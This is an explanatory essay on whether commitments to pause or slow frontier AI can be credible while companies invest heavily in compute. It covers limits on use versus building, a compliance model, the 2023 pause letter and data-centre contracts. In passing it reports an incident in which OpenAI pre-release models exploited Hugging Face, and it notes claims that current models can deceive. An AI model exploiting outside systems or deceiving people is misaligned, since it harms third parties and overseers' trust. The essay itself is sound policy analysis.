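# Pausing or slowing frontier AI: can the commitments be credible while companies keep investing in computing power?

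## What would a pause or slowdown restrict, and when is a promise to slow down credible?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to the largest training runs. Since then, researchers, campaigners and some employees of frontier companies have proposed that developers stop improving their frontier models for a while, or improve them more slowly. Some of them fear that people will lose control of AI systems, while others want time to prepare for cyberattacks, engineered viruses or mass unemployment. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington,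 has examined this request at length.

The same companies are spending heavily on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. According to *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic, the developer of Claude, almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Any promise to slow down would therefore come from companies that are buying the capacity to develop AI faster. Whether such a promise is credible depends on what it restricts and what a company would gain by breaking it.

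### Where the compute goes

A frontier company uses its compute to serve customers, do capability research, and do safety research. Serving customers brings in the revenue and mostly means inference, which is running a finished model. Capability research means training stronger models and running the experiments that lead to them. Some safety research needs a great deal of compute, for instance to monitor models while they work.

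Outsiders know the proportions only roughly. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or about 60% and 40%. The training run that produces a released model is a small part of the research share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate it at about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and unreleased models. These are shares of spending. The final run's share of computation is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a big training run does. Neither breakdown lists safety research separately.

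The uses are also hard to separate. When a company's researchers use AI agents to write code for the next model, the chips are running inference, but the purpose is capability research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling about every month. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore counts only inference for outside customers as commercial use. The group also doubts that a regulator could cleanly separate safety research from capability research, because most projects will probably involve both.

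Compute matters so much because scaling it "has driven much of the progress in AI so far", according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). More compute allows larger training runs, and training a bigger model on more data has fairly predictably produced a better one. More compute also helps companies develop better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation. An algorithm that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so companies have to test it at scale. Epoch AI says this is why most of the leading companies' compute spending goes to experiments. A company with more chips can test more ideas, and it can now also run more AI agents to come up with them.

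For the most part, the same chips can be used to serve customers, do research or train models. A company that serves customers on a cluster today can decide on its own to train a model on many of those chips later. One exception is the capacity that cloud companies such as Amazon and Google operate to sell access to Claude. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to shift such capacity to research. It estimates that this capacity was roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, so Anthropic could still shift most of its compute.

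### Limits on use and limits on building

Proposals to slow AI down differ mainly in the point at which they intervene.

| What the rule restricts | Example of a rule | What stays open to the company | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | No single run above a set amount of computation | Experiments and better algorithms below the ceiling | Use |
| Capability research | A cap on research compute, or a minimum share for other work | Serving customers, safety research | Use |
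| New models in AI research | Only models at least nine months old may assist | Research by people and by older models | Use |
| Model releases | No public release above a set capability | Training stronger models and using them in-house | Use |
| Chip purchases | A ceiling on the chips a company may acquire | Any work on the chips it has | Building |
| Data-centre construction | A ban on new sites | Any work at existing sites, including with newer chips | Building |

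A pause or slowdown could restrict the work that chips may do (a limit on use) or the number of chips available to do it (a limit on building). Under a limit on use, a company can keep adding compute, and it can reverse course as fast as its engineers can reassign the machines. Reversing a limit on building takes much longer, because a company that never built the data centre must first find land, power and chips. But a limit on building does not restrict the compute already in place, so by itself it lets the company use every chip it owns for capability research.

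Among the limits on use, a ceiling on training runs is the simplest to state, but it restricts only the last step of development. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the ceiling would not control how fast algorithms improve, because that work happens in experiments. He would cap a company's total research compute, tax research compute below the cap at a rising rate, and keep the ceiling on single runs as a backstop against evasion.

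The AI Futures Project would also limit capability research, but indirectly, through what this reference calls a compute floor. This rule reserves a minimum share of compute for customers or for safety research. In the group's illustrative figures, 70% goes to outside customers, 25% to safety research and the remaining 5% to capability research. The company must publish the results of its safety research, so that any capability advance it slipped in would benefit its competitors equally. The group assumes that this published work would advance capabilities about as much as using another 5% of compute for capability research. If the customer share rises to 100%, the floor becomes a pause, since the company could run no frontier training. It could still make its existing models cheaper to run, and it might have stockpiled training data before the rule took effect.

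The AI Futures Project also suggested the nine-month rule in the table. The rule targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. While each generation is only a little better than the last, a nine-month lag slows a company only slightly. If AI-driven research ever becomes very fast, the same lag will keep the company from using a far stronger assistant and slow it much more. Someone who doubts that research will speed up in this way can accept the rule expecting it to have little effect, which may make it easier to agree on.

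Limits on releases are the weakest of these restrictions for this purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. In its disclosure, OpenAI described the pre-release model involved as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, so a limit on public releases would not have applied to it.

Limits on building draw a different complaint, which is that they restrict too much. felipecalerof objects that a moratorium on data centres would hold back the everyday use of AI as much as research, and would also restrict specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. IFP calls a ban on data centres potentially "draconian" and wants companies to move compute away from risky research and toward customers or safety work, without limiting construction. Limits on how companies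 use compute have the better case on economic grounds. But companies would keep adding chips under such limits, which would increase the reward for breaking them and so affect whether a company would keep its word.

### Pause, slowdown and conditional pause

A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier models. A slowdown, or pacing, lets improvement continue at a deliberately reduced rate. felipecalerof treats the two as different degrees of braking, and imagines a policy that first slows progress, then stops it for a time, then lets it resume slowly. IFP's version of pacing would be slow only compared with the rate that unrestrained automation could reach. A company would move resources out of automated AI research only after that research crossed a defined danger threshold, and IFP expects that models might still improve much faster than they do in 2026.

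A slowdown is harder to verify than a full stop, which weakens its credibility. Inspectors can check a full stop by determining whether any frontier training is happening, but for a slowdown they must measure how much is happening and agree on what counts.

A conditional pause is a promise to pause if named competitors do the same. Fudan University describes a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, subject to verification, on the reasoning that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Anthropic appears to hold a similar position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing for its share sale as saying that it will not limit the pace of frontier development by itself and that most such measures have to cover the whole industry. This condition protects the company from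 standing still while others advance, but it also means that the pause can't begin until somebody can establish that the others have stopped.

A pause or slowdown can be voluntary or mandatory. Fortune reports that OpenAI's safety policy includes a voluntary pledge to pause development at "critical", the highest risk tier it defines, until the company can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have reached that tier, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had at the time of the report. Under a voluntary policy, the company that made the promise also decides whether its terms apply.

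Under a mandatory limit, a government decides whether companies must slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks that the US government could already, with little preparation, order American companies to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an agreement that would halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. A mandatory limit still depends on trust, but part of that trust shifts from the companies to the governments, which have to remain willing to enforce the rule against their own firms.

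### When a promise is credible

A company can make a promise sincerely and still break it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy. The best plan to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once other people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it declares that it will never pay for dams and levees there. But once houses stand on the plain, it makes sense to protect them. Builders can foresee this, so they build despite the declaration.

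An AI company that pledges in January to stop its research in December is in the same position as the government. It may sincerely want everyone to stop when it makes the pledge, but by December it may have a new data centre, a promising experiment and a competitor three months behind, all of which are reasons to continue. Rivals who can foresee this will give the pledge little weight and prepare to race.

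In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a person making a promise can gain by giving up freedom of choice, provided that the other side can see it happen. He gave the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would free his hostage if he could trust the hostage to stay silent. The hostage would promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggested that the hostage give the kidnapper material for blackmail, which the kidnapper could use if the hostage talked. He made the same point about companies, which can make promises that others will rely on because they can be sued, even though being open to lawsuits looks like a burden.

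A credible commitment, then, is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep when the time comes. For a company weighing whether to break a pause, the test fits on one line, the compliance condition:

G ≤ p × L

A company that breaks the promise gains G and, with probability p, is caught and loses L. Its average gain from cheating is therefore G minus p × L. If this is zero or less, the company has no reason to cheat.

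Suppose that secretly resuming research is worth $10 billion to a company, that it has a 50% chance of being caught, and that being caught would cost it $15 billion. The expected loss is 0.5 × $15 billion, or $7.5 billion, which is less than the gain, so the company breaks its promise. If better inspection raises the chance of detection to 80% and nothing else changes, the expected loss rises to $12 billion and the company keeps its promise. The company's choice changes when the chance of detection equals the gain from cheating divided by the loss from being caught (G/L), which here is two-thirds.

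G has to be a net figure. A company may have its own reasons to go slowly, above all the danger of the model it would otherwise build, and the value it places on these must be subtracted from the gain before the comparison. If the company in the example valued avoiding that danger at a further $3 billion, G would fall to $7 billion and it would keep the promise even at 50-50 odds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, points out that the deduction could cancel the whole gain. In his illustration, the risk of human extinction is 10% if two rivals both hold back and 50% if one of them rushes ahead. A party that believed those numbers might well prefer to hold back for as long as the other did, even without inspections. But as Carlsmith says, a competitor that thinks the danger is imaginary will make no such deduction.

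L is the loss the company expects if a violation is detected, including fines, lost customers, staff resignations and, under a conditional pause, the return of every competitor to full speed. A government that threatens a $15 billion penalty is also making a promise it may not want to keep when the time comes, because the offender may be a major employer or a supplier to the armed forces. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would impose the penalty, L is worth $7.5 billion. Even certain detection would then not be enough to deter a secret violation worth $10 billion to the company.

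All three terms change during a pause. Inspectors may get better at their work, which raises p, but more efficient algorithms lower it by letting a cheating company do the same research on fewer chips. L may grow as the company gains business that a scandal would put at risk, or shrink as public alarm fades and officials lose interest. G is likely to rise if chips keep arriving and algorithms keep improving, because a company that resumes research can then advance further than it could have at the start. felipecalerof argues that the incentive to defect grows with compute overhang, the computing power that accumulates during a pause and allows faster progress afterwards. In the worked example, once G passes $15 billion, no inspection regime can make the promise credible, because even if the company were certain to be caught, cheating would cost it less than it gained. A limit on building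 directly slows the accumulation of chips that raises G, which a limit on use does not.

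## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and what came of it?

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The institute released it about a week after OpenAI launched GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public. No frontier company paused in response. The episode is still useful for judging later proposals because the signatories put their terms in writing and the companies left a fairly good public record of what they did next.

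### The terms of the letter

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If it could not be arranged quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit whether developers followed them. Other AI research could continue, but the signatories wanted more of it to focus on making existing systems accurate, transparent and reliable.

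This was a narrow limit on use. The letter did not define "more powerful", but nine days later the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the total computation in a training run and applying the pause above some threshold. Companies could still have run experiments below that threshold and improved their algorithms. OpenAI's competitors also had plenty of room to grow before they reached it. The institute's April brief for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), drew on an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI to report that training GPT-4 took roughly 700% more compute than training the next largest model.

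The letter's signatories wanted regulators to track "large pools of computational capability". They also quoted a statement by OpenAI that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for creating new models, and said that point had come. Taken literally, this goes further than a six-month pause, but it still concerns only how companies use their chips. The letter set no limit on buying chips or building data centres, so a company could have doubled its hardware without breaking any of the letter's terms.

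Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories when the letter came out. The number reached 27,565 by 5 May and passed 30,000 by September. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The institute's staff drafted the text with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before the institute could check who was signing.

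The signatories included Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, and three researchers at Google's DeepMind. The published list of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, who would have had to carry out the pause.

### What the companies did in the six months

OpenAI came closest to doing what the signatories wanted, though for its own reasons. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", Gizmodo reported. He called the letter "sort of silly" because an earlier draft had said that it was training GPT-5. On 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months, a period that ran almost two months past the end of the proposed pause. He remained free to change that schedule, and the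 transcript, U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows him saying that he saw no reason not to train a new model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also said that the company was doing other things "on top of GPT-4" which raised safety issues that the letter had left out.

Google was probably training a model well above GPT-4's level around the time when the letter's signatories wanted everyone to stop. At its developer conference in May, Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". Epoch AI later estimated that training the largest version of the first Gemini took about 50 trillion trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 21 trillion trillion for GPT-4. Both figures are rough, and Google did not say which version it was training in May.

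Musk's conduct attracted more comment because he had signed the letter. In July he launched a new AI company, xAI, and Fortune (2023) relayed a newspaper report that he had already acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for it. Two days after the launch he said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). None of this broke the letter's terms, which did not ask anyone to refrain from founding a company or buying chips. It may not have been insincere either, since someone who wants everybody to stop can still decide to compete once it is clear that nobody will. But the chips gave xAI the means to go far beyond the letter's ceiling later. Epoch AI estimates that its Grok-3, released in early 2025, used about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

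Spending on hardware rose steeply during the same months. NVIDIA (2023) reported data-centre revenue of $10.32 billion for the quarter ending 30 July, up 141% from the previous quarter and 171% from a year earlier. That figure covers all its data-centre customers, many of whom were not building frontier models. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would be better off if people used its products less. On 25 September, three days after the six months ran out, Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. According to the announcement quoted in Axios' *Amazon makes billion-dollar AI move with Anthropic* (2023), Anthropic would use Amazon's own chips to build and train its future models.

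### Objections and replies

Many critics asked what the companies would do with the time. Altman told the senators that he did not know what would follow a six-month pause, other than perhaps another six months. He preferred safety standards that a model had to meet before training, although he expected that OpenAI would one day need to stop after finding something it did not understand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held a version of this objection when he came out in favour of slowing down in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He said that studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.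 He thinks that current models show what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei has a good argument about laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted time for governments to act. The institute conceded in its FAQs that new regulators, audits and liability rules would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. Larsen (2023), in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, did not favour a pause at the time and thought one would be useful only if governments used it to set up rules that would outlast it. On that view, six months was too short for the purpose that best justified a pause. Amodei's objection also bears on whether the companies would have kept their word, because a developer who sees no safety benefit in waiting has no reason to give up the commercial gain from carrying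 on.

Other critics doubted that anyone could make a pause happen. Senator Cory Booker told the May hearing that there was no body to enforce one and that "nobody's pausing". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, agreed with him, saying that a pause was not realistic and that he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems. He would rather have held back the release of new systems to 100 million people or more until somebody outside the company had reviewed them. The institute knew that its signatories disagreed and said that this was fine. It probably was for a public appeal, but the disagreement left companies and legislators unsure which policy the signatories were proposing. In a debate that September, Davidmanheim (2023) argued in *What's in a Pause?* that agreeing or disagreeing with a moratorium means little until someone has said what it includes, and when and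 how it would work.

The vagueness also made the proposal easy to exaggerate. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley described it as a moratorium on any further AI development, and Marcus corrected him. *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, described the proposal as a general freeze on AI research and deployment, and recommended a pause on "dystopian AI thinking" instead.

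Some critics accused the letter of hype because they thought it made chatbots sound far more powerful than they were. The institute replied that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It added that existing systems could already do harm, citing researchers who had used a drug-design model to generate new biochemical weapons. Others, including Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who co-wrote a paper cited in the letter's first footnote, objected that such scenarios distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. The institute answered that people could work on both kinds of harm, and pointed to its support for European rules on AI and liability. Both disputes are more about whether a pause was worthwhile than about whether companies would have kept to one.

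The institute cited recombinant DNA research as a precedent. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, then resumed them under agreed rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. That pause held, but the biologists had much less money at stake than the AI companies did in 2023. Genentech, the first company to build a large business on the technique, was founded in 1976, the year after the conference.

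Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter asked for too little. In a *Time* article published a week after the letter's date, he argued that making advanced AI safe might take decades and that the world needed an indefinite halt. He wanted governments to shut down the large chip clusters, track every AI chip sold, lower the permitted size of training runs as algorithms improved, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The airstrike proposal attracted most of the attention, but the rest of the article covered practical questions the letter had passed over, including what to do about the hardware.

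### How the letter fares against the compliance condition

No company promised to pause, so the compliance condition (G ≤ p × L) can only show whether a company that had made that promise would have had reason to keep it.

The institute did offer an argument about G, the gain from breaking the promise. It believed the companies would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. This would work as long as each company trusted the others. But a joint pause would also have made cheating more valuable, since a company that secretly kept training would pull ahead of rivals that had stopped. Nothing in the letter kept G from growing, either. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales more than doubled in the middle of the six months, so a company that resumed training in late September could have used considerably more compute than it had in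 March.

The signatories wanted verification but did not name an inspector or a method. Outsiders had only Altman's word that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Better inspection would have made no difference in Google's case, because the company announced on stage that it was training Gemini. Detection was certain but there was no penalty, so the expected penalty (p × L) was zero and any gain justified going ahead.

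The loss therefore had the least substance of the three terms. The letter's only sanction was the government moratorium, which would have applied to companies that had paused as well as those that had not. The threat of it might have pushed the industry to act together, but it gave no single company a reason to pause first. A moratorium was also unlikely. By May, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, had said he would be "very, very worried" about a complete stop while adversaries moved ahead.

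The April policy brief supplied much of what the letter lacked. The institute recommended that governments:

- let developers use large amounts of compute only after a full risk assessment;
- monitor how data centres use their compute, and require chip firmware that alerts regulators to unauthorised training runs;
- make developers of general-purpose AI strictly liable for the harm it causes, meaning liable even if they were not careless.

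Monitoring would have made a company that broke the pause more likely to be caught. Liability and the threat of losing access to compute would have increased what it stood to lose. The brief treated chips as the easiest part of AI development to monitor, since only a few firms make them and regulators can count them, but it did not propose a limit on how many a company could own. All of these measures needed legislation, which could hardly have taken effect within the six months.

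Altman endorsed a heavier penalty than anything in the letter. He told the senators he would create an agency to license the most capable AI efforts, with the power to revoke licences. Losing a licence could mean a frontier company losing its main business. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Congress had passed no such law when the six months ended, so Altman's proposal had placed no restrictions on OpenAI.

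The letter's failure is weak evidence against pauses in general, because the companies had strong reasons to continue and the letter had no inspectors or penalties to stop them. The failure does not show how the same companies would have behaved under an agreement that had both.

### The effect on public debate

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the effort behind the letter as the institute's president, said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said he mainly wanted to let people voice their worries about AI without being dismissed as Luddites. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the institute, said the organisers had wanted to see how people would respond.

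By that measure the letter did well. Senators questioned Altman about it within two months. When the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the EU's AI law and polls in which Americans favoured a slowdown. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new and politicians would have had questions about them anyway. Marcus was less impressed than the organisers. He complained in the same press release of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities", and noted that no new laws had passed.

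Governments took further steps over the next six months. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, a first-anniversary review by the institute's executive director, pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. These measures covered matters such as sharing test results and cooperating on safety, but none required a company to stop training. Aguirre wrote that the companies had if anything sped up, "with vast investments in infrastructure", and concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on them.

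### From the letter to a standing campaign

In October 2023, Miotti and Wasil (2023) argued in *Taking control*, a paper from the campaign group Control AI, that voluntary commitments by companies were inadequate to address the risk of extinction. They proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any one system and a multinational body to oversee advanced AI.

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job as a chief executive on hold to start PauseAI, a protest movement, in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. Its first demonstration was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, its members protested in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul. PauseAI wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It also wants the training of powerful general systems to be allowed only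 if developers can guarantee their safety. Meindertsma has called for binding treaties and cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A treaty with inspectors would at least give outsiders a way to detect violations and governments a legal basis for punishing them.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

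The 2025 signatories replaced the six-month limit with conditions for lifting the ban, which answers Altman's question about what happens when the time runs out. But a ban with no end date is harder to keep because compute overhang has longer to build up. The statement did not mention chips or data centres, and it did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the ban.

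## Does money already committed to data centres make a pause harder to keep?

Five technology companies plan to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, mainly data centres, chips and power supply, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Cloud companies and the AI developers that rent from them have also signed contracts for many years ahead. Some commentators conclude that a pause has become nearly impossible. *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause* (marcom, 2026), a marketing post for a software firm, argues that every new data centre gives more people a stake in carrying on, until no government could bear the cost of stopping.

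A company owes money under a signed contract whether or not it pauses, so the bill alone gives it no reason to break a promise to pause. Whether it keeps the promise depends more on how much its research chips could earn if it stopped doing research, whether it could still pay its bills, and how cheaply it could start again.

### What the companies owe

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by the end of October, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc summarised in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). Alphabet accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The total includes $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other orders. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so their businesses no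 longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments.

The count is rough because the companies report these obligations in different ways and some of the money is for things other than data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware. 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count, adds that the count leaves out existing leases and debt, and that Microsoft's purchase orders date from June.

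Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, in an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, so the payments due in those 12 months slightly exceed a year of revenue at that rate.

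The figures for OpenAI come from documents that journalists have seen. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that the company had around $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute, but no debt. It recorded only $46 million of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, because it rents its data centres from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

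OpenAI can change a spending projection more easily than a contract. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* reports that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in spending by 2030, months after Sam Altman had spoken of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. The July figure was 43% higher than $600 billion, though it may cover more kinds of spending. The cost of a pause depends on how much of this spending OpenAI could still avoid.

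Adding these totals together would also count some capacity twice. When Anthropic promises money to Amazon, and Amazon orders chips and buildings to serve Anthropic, both companies report a commitment for partly the same capacity. marcom gives a worldwide total of $7.6 trillion over five years, more than twice the Bloomberg total, but names no source. Without one, readers can't separate signed contracts from forecasts, so the figure can't support a claim about what companies owe.

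### How the money gets tied up

A frontier data centre depends on a series of contracts, and companies sign most of them before they know what the compute will earn. The first covers the site. A cloud company or specialist developer secures land and electricity, then builds the data centre or leases it, in some cases for 30 years. Buildings and power make up only about a third of a data centre's cost, and computing equipment makes up the rest, according to a Brookings Institution study described in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026).

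Companies often borrow money to buy the chips. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral. Used chips lose value as better ones arrive, so lenders also want contracts in which a customer has agreed to pay for the computing. Suppliers provide finance too. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

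The AI developer's own contract supports much of this borrowing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the minimum Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic's May 2026 contract with SpaceX, which also runs Elon Musk's AI business, is much looser. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's prospectus.

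| Supplier | What Anthropic pays | Period | How Anthropic can reduce the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If it spends less than the minimum, it still owes the difference |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel for a breach by Microsoft, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
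| SpaceX (May contract) | $1.25 billion a month | Until May 2029 | Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice |

How much money a contract commits a company to spend depends heavily on its exit terms. Anthropic's May contract with SpaceX is worth nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026), but Anthropic could leave it after paying about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion. Anthropic has no comparable exit option in its $110 billion agreement with Amazon.

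Anthropic is also beginning to lease data centres of its own through partners, who will find the sites and run them. The rent will total $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

The series ends with the customers whose payments are supposed to cover everything else. Most have promised very little. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, roughly 15% of what it must pay for compute and other purchases in the year from October.

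The equipment also loses value while it sits idle. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta moved to five and a half. If a chip is useful for five years, a six-month pause uses up a tenth of its life. Six months' rent on the data centres Anthropic leases averages about $12.5 billion. The company could avoid losing all of that by using the chips for other work, but it could not save unused computing time for later.

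### Who else would lose from a pause

A cloud company with a guaranteed minimum gets paid during a pause as long as its customer stays solvent. Its main risks are default and the loss of later orders. Oracle is especially exposed, because OpenAI's $300 billion contract with it equals about 45% of the $664 billion in contracted sales that Oracle had yet to deliver as of August. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tracks the deal, notes that a downgrade by S&P in July left Oracle's credit rating close to junk. Amazon is less exposed, because Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 19% of the future sales that Amazon's cloud business has under contract. But *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon also put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Amazon could therefore lose both as a supplier and as an investor.

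Chipmakers depend on new orders, which a limit on building data centres would cut directly. A limit on using them might also reduce orders, if AI companies decided they needed fewer chips for research. Semiconductor shares fell on the Monday after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, as Prior reported in *Wall Street Dismisses AI Slowdown Fears* (2026), but one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors would do in a pause. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to Amodei that week by urging developers to "run as fast as you can" while taking responsibility for safety, according to The CODEW's *Daily Tech Briefing* (2026).

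Lenders had already become more cautious. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's newsletter on the financing of the AI build-out (2026). He points to delayed projects, public opposition and doubts about how soon the revenue will arrive. Amodei published his essay in the middle of September, so it can't have caused most of the fall. Still, a pause that began in such a market would make it harder for heavily indebted companies to replace loans as they came due.

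Shareholders could lose more than any of these groups. Anthropic's offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and investors who pay that much expect the company to grow a great deal. If a pause led them to cut the valuation by a tenth, shareholders would lose $150 billion, more than twice what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the next year. Executives and staff who own shares would also lose money.

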